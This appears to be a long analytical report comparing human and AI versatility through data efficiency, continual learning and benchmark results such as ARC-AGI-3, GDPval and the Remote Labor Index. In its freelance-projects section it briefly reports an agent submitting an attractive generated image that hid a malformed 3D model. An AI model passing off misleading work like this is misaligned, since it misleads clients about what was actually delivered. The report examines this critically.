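The amount of data a system needs affects the range of things it can learn. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition in training language models, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Brodsky writes in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that the largest models train on text that would take a person half a million years to read. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, that is about 20 trillion words, or 200,000 times what the child hears.

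BabyLM entrants may train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. In the first round in 2023, the winning entries did better on the organisers' language tests than models trained on trillions of words. A model therefore seems able to learn a great deal of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. The tests did not cover writing software or passing medical exams, where much of the extra text probably helps.

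Those entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that entries using more computation in training tended to score higher. A child does not hear the same years of speech hundreds of times, so the models were less like children than one would think from their word counts. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text.

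LeCun objects that comparing word counts leaves out most of what a child learns from. According to Brodsky, LeCun points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in as much data through vision as the biggest language models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

Whether the amounts of text and visual data are similar depends on where between the eye and the brain the visual data is measured. Twenty trillion words take up about 100 terabytes. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second at most, while *The restless brain* gives much lower figures for what leaves the retina and what reaches the visual cortex. Over 16,000 hours, these rates give very different totals.

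| Where the information is measured | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve, highest estimate | 100,000,000 | 720 terabytes |
| Optic nerve, lower estimate | 1,000,000 | 7 terabytes |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 72 gigabytes |
| Information used in conscious tasks | 10 | 72 megabytes |

LeCun's comparison requires a rate near the top of the table. Even at that rate, much of the visual data is repetition, because a scene usually changes little from one moment to the next. Blind children also learn to speak and reason. LeCun answers that they learn through touch, but touch would have to supply a similar amount of data for his comparison to hold.

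Zheng and Meister doubt that visual experience adds much information. They discuss kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Learning that lines lie within a 40-degree range, rather than the full 180, amounts to only about 2 bits. But a child also learns what thousands of objects look like and how they behave, and the kitten example doesn't show how many bits that takes.

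The way children gather data may matter more than the amount. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes eight-month-olds who throw toy after toy from a highchair and watch them fall. By ten months, infants have learned that unsupported objects drop. A baby can test a guess by choosing what to throw, while a language model in ordinary training doesn't choose its text. LeCun also says that learning from video has proved much harder for machines than learning from text. In the 2024 BabyLM round, entrants could train models on captioned pictures, but none of these models beat the organisers' baselines. This is weak evidence against LeCun's view, since looking at captioned pictures is very different from handling toys.

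Evolution probably gives children a head start too. Zheng and Meister calculate that the whole human genome contains at most about 0.8 gigabytes of information. Much of that has nothing to do with the brain, so whatever children inherit that helps them learn from so few words must be compact. If engineers knew what it was, they could store an equivalent on a memory stick.

People currently need far fewer words than models do to learn a first language, but that does not mean they need less data for every later skill. A trained model can learn some tasks from a few examples, as Lampinen's models did with nested sentences.

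### Learning without forgetting

Learning a new skill widens a system's range only if the system keeps its old ones. Researchers call learning new skills without losing old ones continual learning. People do it fairly well. Someone who takes up the violin does not forget how to drive, though they will gradually forget a language they never speak.

Artificial networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, because the same connections serve many skills. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one, and then on sums that add two. As the network learned the second set, it quickly lost its ability to do the first. Training adjusted the connections to reduce errors on the current sums, and nothing protected the settings that the earlier sums relied on.

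The brain seems to reduce this problem by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and replaying them later, partly during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually. Engineers can do something similar by mixing old examples into the new training. They can also protect the connections that matter most to old skills, or add new connections and leave the old ones unchanged.

How much a network forgets depends heavily on the training method. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts, then tested it on general-knowledge questions it could previously answer. Ordinary retraining cut its score by 89%, while a method that changed only a small, selected part of its memory cut it by 11%. Forgetting on the larger scale is therefore not inevitable in networks. But an 11% loss after one batch of facts would still be serious for a system that had to learn something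 every day.

In 2026, the connections in most commercial language models still don't change between releases. An assistant can save notes and reread them, which works well for a customer's address but less well for a skill that takes practice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on one test of AGI. Developers can widen a model's range without much forgetting by retraining it on old and new material together, but this is slow and expensive. These models mostly cannot pick up a company's habits on their own over a few weeks, as a new employee does.

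### The brain's own limits

Because brains are made of living cells, their speed and capacity are limited. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the finding that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, and adds that the brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image. Neurons rarely spike more than a few hundred times a second, while computer chips complete billions of cycles in that time. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, and many fibres in the brain are far slower. A bigger brain would hold more neurons, but signals would take longer to cross it.

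Slow signals mainly reduce proficiency, since a person with a pencil can often do the same work as a computer, only more slowly. A short life more directly limits the range of skills a person can learn. Forty years of full-time work come to about 80,000 hours. If a skilled trade takes 5,000 hours to learn, one person could learn 16 trades in that time, with no hours left to practise them.

People cannot copy what they know into another brain. At 10 bits a second, a person would take about 25,000 years to pass on one terabyte, while an ordinary office network can copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. Each new person has to learn from the beginning, though teachers and books speed this up.

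The brain has a partial advantage in energy use. At 20 watts, it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 1,300 megawatt-hours. This difference matters for the range of things a system can learn, but the developer trains the model only once and can then run any number of copies.

In *Will AI ever be as flexible as human intelligence?*, Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023) asked 17 neuroscientists for their opinions. Xin Jin thought machines could become more flexible than people, because engineers who understood how the brain learns could reproduce that process in machines that don't need oxygen or rest. Alison Barth pointed to the energy that AI needs. She also said that living things carry the instructions to repair themselves, but an AI system may not be able to replace its own damaged parts.

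## Test results that compare the range of humans and AI

Comparing what people and machines can do requires tests, because measurements of the brain show only what it has to work with. Most benchmarks cover one skill, such as programming, so a high score mainly shows proficiency in that skill. A test of versatility has to cover many skills and score people and machines on the same scale. Some researchers have adapted the tests psychologists give to people, while others have built tasks that neither people nor machines have practised.

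### Ten areas of ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in thinking tasks. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

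The list has ten areas, each worth a tenth of the total. The table shows the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | Write a clear, well-organised text | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 40% | 100% |
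| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | Keep track of a list of digits as it changes | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | Remember the gist of a story | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories | Recall facts without making any up | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | Notice what is missing from an object in a picture | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing | Keep to a musical beat | 0% | 60% |
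| Speed | Respond quickly to a signal | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI systems are narrower than well-educated people overall but far better at some tasks. Scores under their definition cannot show that a machine has a wider range than people, because 100% means matching one well-educated adult in every ability listed, so a model gets no extra credit for knowing more subjects than any one person. The list also leaves out physical skills because it is meant to measure mental abilities, not limbs or sensors.

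In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website, so their latest score, 57%, is for a model from 2025. Later models may have very different strengths and weaknesses.

### How averaging changes the total

The total is an ordinary average, so a strong area can make up for a weak one. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that abilities depend on each other. For instance, someone who reads well but forgets every lesson won't learn a trade.

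Weak areas lower the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product, so for two scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary mean is 50 but the geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories, so its ten scores have a geometric mean of 0, although their ordinary mean is 57. If it had scored 30 for storing memories, the ordinary mean would have risen only to 60, but the geometric mean would have risen to 54.

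Fourati treats both as cases of one formula,

mean = (average of score^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of p give still more weight to the weakest areas. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

These figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. The formula doesn't work with them, so each zero is replaced with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. If the replacement were a thousand times smaller, the mean would be about 8, even though the model would be the same.

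The geometric mean also gives odd results for people. A well-educated deaf adult who scored zero for hearing and full marks for everything else would have an ordinary mean of 90 and a geometric mean of 0, yet few people would say this person lacks general intelligence. The ordinary mean makes sense if the areas matter separately, and the geometric mean if most tasks need all of them at once.

Both averages mix versatility with proficiency. Counting the areas in which a system reaches a pass mark separates the two, but the count depends on the mark chosen. GPT-5 passes eight areas if the mark is 40%, five at 50% and three at 90%.

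### Whether AI abilities rise and fall together

An average doesn't show whether the abilities it combines are related. Psychologists usually use "general intelligence" to mean that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain it. To estimate how strong the pattern is, statisticians find the weighted total of test scores that accounts for the most variation in people's scores. For humans, this total typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

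If four tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the share is (1 + 3r) / 4. It is 25% for unrelated tests and 100% for perfectly correlated ones.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the same calculation with language models as the test-takers. He grouped the models by release date and used four benchmarks: one of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of programming.

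| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of variation in one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

When the link between abilities was strongest, a model that was better at mathematics was almost always better at programming and general knowledge too. The link weakened when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised, with some better at searching for solutions and others at recalling facts.

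The samples are too small to establish this. Even if the benchmarks are unrelated, one factor must account for at least a third of the variation with four models, and at least half with three. Krakauer calls such results provisional. He also cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. That is close to his latest figure, so the 92% may be unusual.

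Old benchmarks could also cause the correlations between tests to decline. When every new model gets nearly all the questions right, the remaining differences may be mostly chance, which doesn't carry over from one test to another. The high correlations could also arise because models improved on all the tests over time, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both increase with age.

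Even a very strong general factor would not show that a system is versatile. Good and bad pocket calculators might rank in the same order on addition, subtraction and multiplication, yet all of them would be narrow. The factor is more relevant to people's tendency to judge AI by human standards, because it indicates how safely a user can infer a model's ability in one field from its success in another.

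### Games that people play for fun

Developers can prepare their models for a familiar benchmark, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well those models handle unfamiliar tasks. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing machines on the whole range of games that people could invent and enjoy. They argue that games are small versions of real activities and so involve nearly every human skill, from planning to dealing with other people.

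The researchers began with 7,500 games from the Apple App Store and Steam, kept 100 that were popular and simple enough to adapt, and had a language model write new versions. People tried these out and asked for corrections. Then 106 participants each played ten of the games for two minutes per game, and seven AI models played all 100. The models could not play in real time, so the testing software paused each game every second while the model chose its next moves and updated its notes.

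The researchers set the median human score in each game to 100, and the best model's geometric mean across the games was 8.5. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so this result does not describe the best systems at the end of 2026.

The figure of 8.5 is an average of very uneven results, so it doesn't show how well the models did in a typical game. They got almost nowhere in 30 to 40% of the games, reached 10 to 30% of the human level in most of the others, and beat the median person at a few easy ones. The researchers raised scores below 1 to 1 before averaging. A hypothetical model that scored 30 in 65 games and 1 in the other 35 would therefore have a geometric mean of about 9 and an ordinary mean of about 20. Readers couldn't tell from either average that the model had failed completely at about a third of the games.

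Models did worst at games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves, so slow reactions probably don't explain the whole gap. But the test covered only casual digital games, which are a small part of what people play, and each participant had only one attempt at each game.

### Pictures that need more than one look

People move their eyes around a picture, form a guess and look again to check it. Vision models usually convert the picture into a fixed sequence of numbers once and reason from that. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark that tests whether models can still return to the picture's details. Its tasks include counting separate fields in an aerial photograph and following one rope through a tangle. The shapes and positions are irregular, so a short description in words would lose the information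 needed for the answer.

In July 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, answered 10.6% of the questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of task, and giving models more time to reason barely helped.

These percentages come from only 85 questions. GPT-5.5 got nine right and Claude Fable 5 got three, so the difference between the two models is not very informative. Answers had to be exactly right, so a model that counted 11 fields instead of 12 got no credit. But the same rule applied to people, and the gap between them and the models is far too large to be luck.

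AI agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs did much better, scoring 24.7 to 50.6%, but they often failed to notice when a program had misread the picture. The agents' scores are useful for judging whether AI could inspect wiring, while the scores without tools are more useful for studying how models see.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 came out after this test, so the July figures can't show whether the gap still exists. Researchers have kept running ARC-AGI-3 on new models, and the results show how quickly such a gap can close.

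### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, thinks that tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because enough training data can make a system highly skilled at a task without much intelligence. In 2019 he proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, someone who masters chess in one year is more intelligent than an equally good player who took ten.

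*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its latest benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is about the range of skills a system can learn, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mostly test what a system can do now.

The benchmark consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell but receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that act with a purpose. They also ran programs that tried up to a million random moves, to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

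Players score points for solving levels in few actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)².

If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. A model that needs fewer than 10 still scores 100%. Later levels count for more because players must combine what they learned in earlier ones.

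The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time, so most people would score well below 100%, even though people can solve every game. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The best model at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World.

Counting actions also favours machines in one way, because a model can produce thousands of words of reasoning before a move without the time, money or energy this takes affecting its score. The foundation chose a single measure so that it could compare people and machines directly. Counting energy as well might change how they rank.

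### How much the harness matters

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the benchmark's games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

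OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's reasoning from move to move and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. A person who forgot their plan after each move would play badly too, so the lower score is one that anthropocentric bias could lead researchers to mistake for evidence that the model lacked an ability.

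OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as long as testers report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. An earlier test shows the problem with such harnesses: with one hand-made for a single game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness supplied a strategy for the game, while OpenAI's settings only let the model remember its own thinking.

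By September, ARC Prize was running both kinds of test itself. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. Both scores were published on the same day, so the difference is not progress over time. When testers allowed only a medium amount of reasoning, Astra's score fell to 38.6% with the Standard harness but only to 98.4% with the Provider Adapter.

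The table shows how the highest scores changed during 2026. The July score for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
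| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard or Provider Adapter | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Standard or Provider Adapter | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Standard or Provider Adapter | 100.0% |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness, so the November scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Those scores do show that models from three companies now score almost perfectly in at least one fair set-up. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to R&D World, this comparison covers the levels Astra completed in a run with OpenAI's adapter, and Astra used about half as many actions per level on average.

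Smaller models remain far behind. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier grid-puzzle benchmarks, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A person who had mastered the first two would probably find the third manageable, but the same prediction about this model would have been badly wrong.

### Whether the models really learned to learn

A model could do well on new games because its developers trained it on a very large number of similar ones, which would make the games less new to the model than to human players. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly assumed that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although nobody had told it which benchmark it was taking or which colours the numbers stood for.

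There are similar doubts about ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the test's format was public. The model's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one common type of puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, although his results can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

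The same suspicion applies to Astra and the November models, which also came out after the format was public. Their scores still have some value, because the games used for scoring were not public and each one had to differ from the others. People have practice too, since many have played hundreds of video games. The results are good evidence that the best models can learn unfamiliar games of this kind with few actions, and weaker evidence about how they would learn something that is not a grid game.

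*ARC-AGI-3* argues that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where software can check their answers during training, while human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". This exaggerates the contrast, because people also reason better about familiar material, as the experiments with believable and unbelievable logic problems showed. The difference may still be large, but measuring it would require a test across many fields.

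### Tests made from what people do easily

People do well on all three sets of new tasks partly because the designers chose tasks that people can do. ARC Prize keeps only games that human testers have solved. Ying and colleagues use games that people can learn and enjoy, and Zhang and colleagues use visual operations that people perform every day. A machine can fail such a test, match people or use fewer actions than they do, but it can't show an ability that people lack, because no task requires one.

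It would be easy to design a benchmark that favors AI, such as one that asks for a summary of a thousand-page report within a minute or for answers in 50 languages. Almost everyone would score close to zero, but nobody would take this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

Ying and colleagues deliberately choose human games. A distribution over every possible game, like the one behind Legg and Hutter's measure, would consist mostly of games that no person would build or want to play. That is a good reason to use human games to test whether a machine could cope with human life, but it doesn't justify treating the result as a measure of general versatility.

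Tests can also bias the comparison by selecting tasks that are hard for machines. In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) promised a successor "verified easy for humans, harder for AI". ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. By July 2026, models had passed 90% on it, and ARC-AGI-3 was already in use. ARC Prize calls the gap it measures between humans and AI a moving target.

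The foundation defines AGI as matching people at learning any skill, so finding another skill that people learn more easily is relevant to its question, though people who think AI has already reached human level may see this as changing the standard. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's view, stated before the results from July onwards, that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. By that standard, those results count as progress.

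Designers of each new test deliberately look for tasks that people learn more easily than machines, so finding a new gap is weak evidence that machines are still as narrow as before. How long each gap lasts is better evidence. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for at most 16 months and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months. Better general learning doesn't fully explain the shorter gaps, because developers also spent more money and had more practice with this style of test each time. If designers could no longer find any such tasks, that would show that machines match the human range. Showing that machines exceed it would still require tasks beyond human ability.

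### What would count as a more versatile machine

The three versions of "versatile" need different evidence. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that phrases like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" don't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checked whether several families of definitions supported the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only definitions based on task performance did. He did all the scoring himself, but GPT-5 also illustrates how much the definition matters. It outperforms most adults on many tasks, yet Hendrycks and colleagues give it a score of 57%.

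The clearest evidence that a machine currently has a wider range than a given person would be a single machine that passes every task the person passes and some that the person fails. That machine would rank higher however the tasks were weighted. If each can do tasks the other can't, the ranking depends on the weights, as in the example of bookkeeping and carpentry.

To compare the range of humans and AI fairly, researchers would have to choose the tasks and the pass mark before seeing any results. They would need some tasks that are easy for people, some that are easy for machines and some that are hard for both. They would also have to compare one machine with one person, because the best scores of several models don't show what any one model can do, just as the combined skills of a surgeon, a violinist and a plumber don't show what one person can do. Several specialised models should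 count as one system only if the test includes the software that chooses between them.

A test of learnable range would ask humans and AI to learn skills that neither has practised, under the same limits on time, examples and energy. The testers would count how many skills each side learned, then repeat some of the earlier tests to check for continual learning. ARC-AGI-3 covers a small part of this by measuring how many actions a player needs to learn a new game, but it doesn't limit energy or check whether learning one game damages any other skill.

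No list of tasks can settle how the ranges of humans and AI compare in principle, because every real test runs for a limited time and uses limited memory.

Every test in this section takes place on a screen, so a machine could score 100% on all of them and still be unable to prepare a simple meal. A fair list of tasks would also have to include work with hands, tools and other people in the same room.

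## Performance in real work and the physical world

A benchmark gives a model a clear question and a scoring rule, but someone who pays for a floor plan or a legal brief wants finished work they can use. Some researchers have therefore given AI systems whole jobs and compared the results with the work of paid professionals.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed through the website Upwork, such as animating an advertisement, redesigning a ring or arranging a song. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. An AI agent, a model that can use software and take many steps on its own, receives the client's instructions and files. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether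 a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika (2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that within about eight months, Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240. Some of this rise comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts.

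The evaluators have to look closely. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture, but the picture came from an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was malformed. A client who received that picture from an architect could reasonably have assumed that the architect's model was good. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. The centre thinks this is because the judge, like the agents, struggles to operate the design software.

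OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers office work. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experienced professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's version with a human one, without knowing which was which. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the best model did at least as well as the professional on just under half of the tasks. In *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI reports a GDPval score of 84.9% for its own new model.

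GPT-5.5 therefore did very well on one set of paid work and very badly on the other.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them for the benchmark | Clients had paid freelancers to do them |
| Typical product | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, videos, 3D models and audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5.5's work at least as good as the professional's | 84.9% | 6.3% |

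Brand and Burnham offer two reasons for the low scores on the RLI: the projects take longer, and models are weaker at images, sound and video than at text. The second probably matters more, because models did no worse on the RLI's longer projects than on its shorter ones. The judging may matter too, since the RLI's evaluators treat the freelancer's version as the standard to meet, while GDPval's graders compared two unlabelled versions.

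Even a perfect score on GDPval would not mean that a model could do the 44 jobs it covers. OpenAI included an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks involved no physical work. Nurses and concierges are therefore on the list, but the benchmark tests only work they could submit as a file. The instructions also give the model everything it needs to know, whereas a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief would help. Brand and Burnham expect that if models score highly, professionals will hand over more tasks to them and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

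Progress on other tests does not always carry over to office work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its own version of GDPval. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a gap of d points gives the lower-rated side an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A 45-point deficit gives an expected win rate of about 44%, so Astra's work would lose slightly more often than it won. Astra took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early. Still, a manager who chose Astra for office work because of its large lead on ARC-AGI-3 might have been disappointed.

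### Research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which agents worked on questions from research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often this would happen. The original researchers knew the questions better than anyone, but they also had their own answers, which may have made them hard to satisfy.

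A computer can score some research more objectively. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to design methods for six AI tasks, including identifying birds in photographs, recognising emotions in text and forecasting weather data. Each agent attempted each task once with a collection of human papers and code and once without it, for a total of 72 attempts. Each attempt could last up to 24 hours and include up to ten solutions.

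The agents matched or beat the best published human result in 10 of the 72 attempts. Eight of these were on the emotion task, one on the bird task and one on the weather task. On another forecasting task, the best agent's error was 35% higher than the human record. An agent that sets a record on one of these tasks may therefore do poorly on another.

Yang and colleagues also compared the main parts of the agents' methods with those of human methods. About 45% of the agents' methods made all the same choices as some human method, and only 3% fell outside the range of designs that the researchers had drawn up from human methods. They conclude that agents mostly reuse and recombine human ideas. But the human methods fit that range by definition, so testing whether agents are less original than people would require measuring how much a typical new human method differs from earlier ones. Many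 human papers also change only one part of an existing method.

Five of the six agents could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of their 60 attempts. In this respect they differed from most researchers, who would normally start by reading what others had tried.

A different team set the human record on each of these six tasks, while each agent had to attempt all six. One researcher with a day for each task would probably not match any of the records. The study is therefore a good test of whether agents can replace the best specialists, but a weak test of whether one agent is more versatile than one researcher.

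### Factories and homes

Neither GDPval nor the RLI includes physical work. The business news site PYMNTS reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, a Google DeepMind system, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. By contrast, robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the Stanford survey cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026).

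Engineers can arrange a production line to suit a robot, deciding where the parts arrive, how bright the light is and what the robot does next. In an unfamiliar home, the cups could be in any cupboard, a chair may block the way, and a shirt on the floor can have any shape. Most adults could still make tea, change a light bulb and comfort a crying child there. People seldom think of this as versatility because nearly everyone can do it, but it is where one person's range most clearly exceeds any machine's.

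The two success rates come from different robots and different tasks, so the gap between them does not measure how much harder homes are. Small errors also add up over a long chore. A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 50-step chore only about 13% of the time (0.96^50). People also make mistakes, such as dropping things, but they usually notice and recover.

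A robot may also fail a task because of its hands, so a failure doesn't necessarily show a limit in its intelligence. Researchers could check by having a person operate the same robot by remote control. If the person can fold the laundry with those grippers, the problem is the robot's software.

### Long tasks and wide ranges

One popular measure of progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Margondai and colleagues report that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. The tasks are mostly in software and research engineering.

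A model can complete longer tasks without being able to do more kinds of task. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million single-digit multiplications. At one per second, a person would need more than 11 days without sleep, while a computer program needs a fraction of a second. Even a very narrow program, one that can only multiply, can therefore complete a task that would take a person more than 11 days.

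Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people also applies a human standard to AI, because it assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI too. The Center for AI Safety accepts this assumption for particular fields such as programming, but found that it did not hold across the RLI, where success rates were level or slightly higher for projects that took people longer. The models couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. They took only minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

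A success rate of one half is also too low for most jobs. Suppose a model is equally likely to go wrong at any moment, and h is the length of task it completes half the time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

0.5^(t/h).

A model that completes 10-hour tasks with 50% reliability would complete tasks of about 3.2 hours with 80% reliability and tasks of about 9 minutes with 99% reliability. Margondai and colleagues report a slightly steeper drop in METR's own data, where task length falls by a factor of roughly four between 50% and 80% reliability.

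### Which humans and which machines

The human side of the comparison could be one brain, one person with tools, or humanity with its culture and division of labour. The machine side could be one model, one model with tools, or all AI systems together. People often mix these levels. For example, some people compare several machines with one person when they say that AI can drive taxis, predict the shapes of proteins and beat everyone at chess, and others compare a machine with billions of people when they reply that AI has never built a civilisation.

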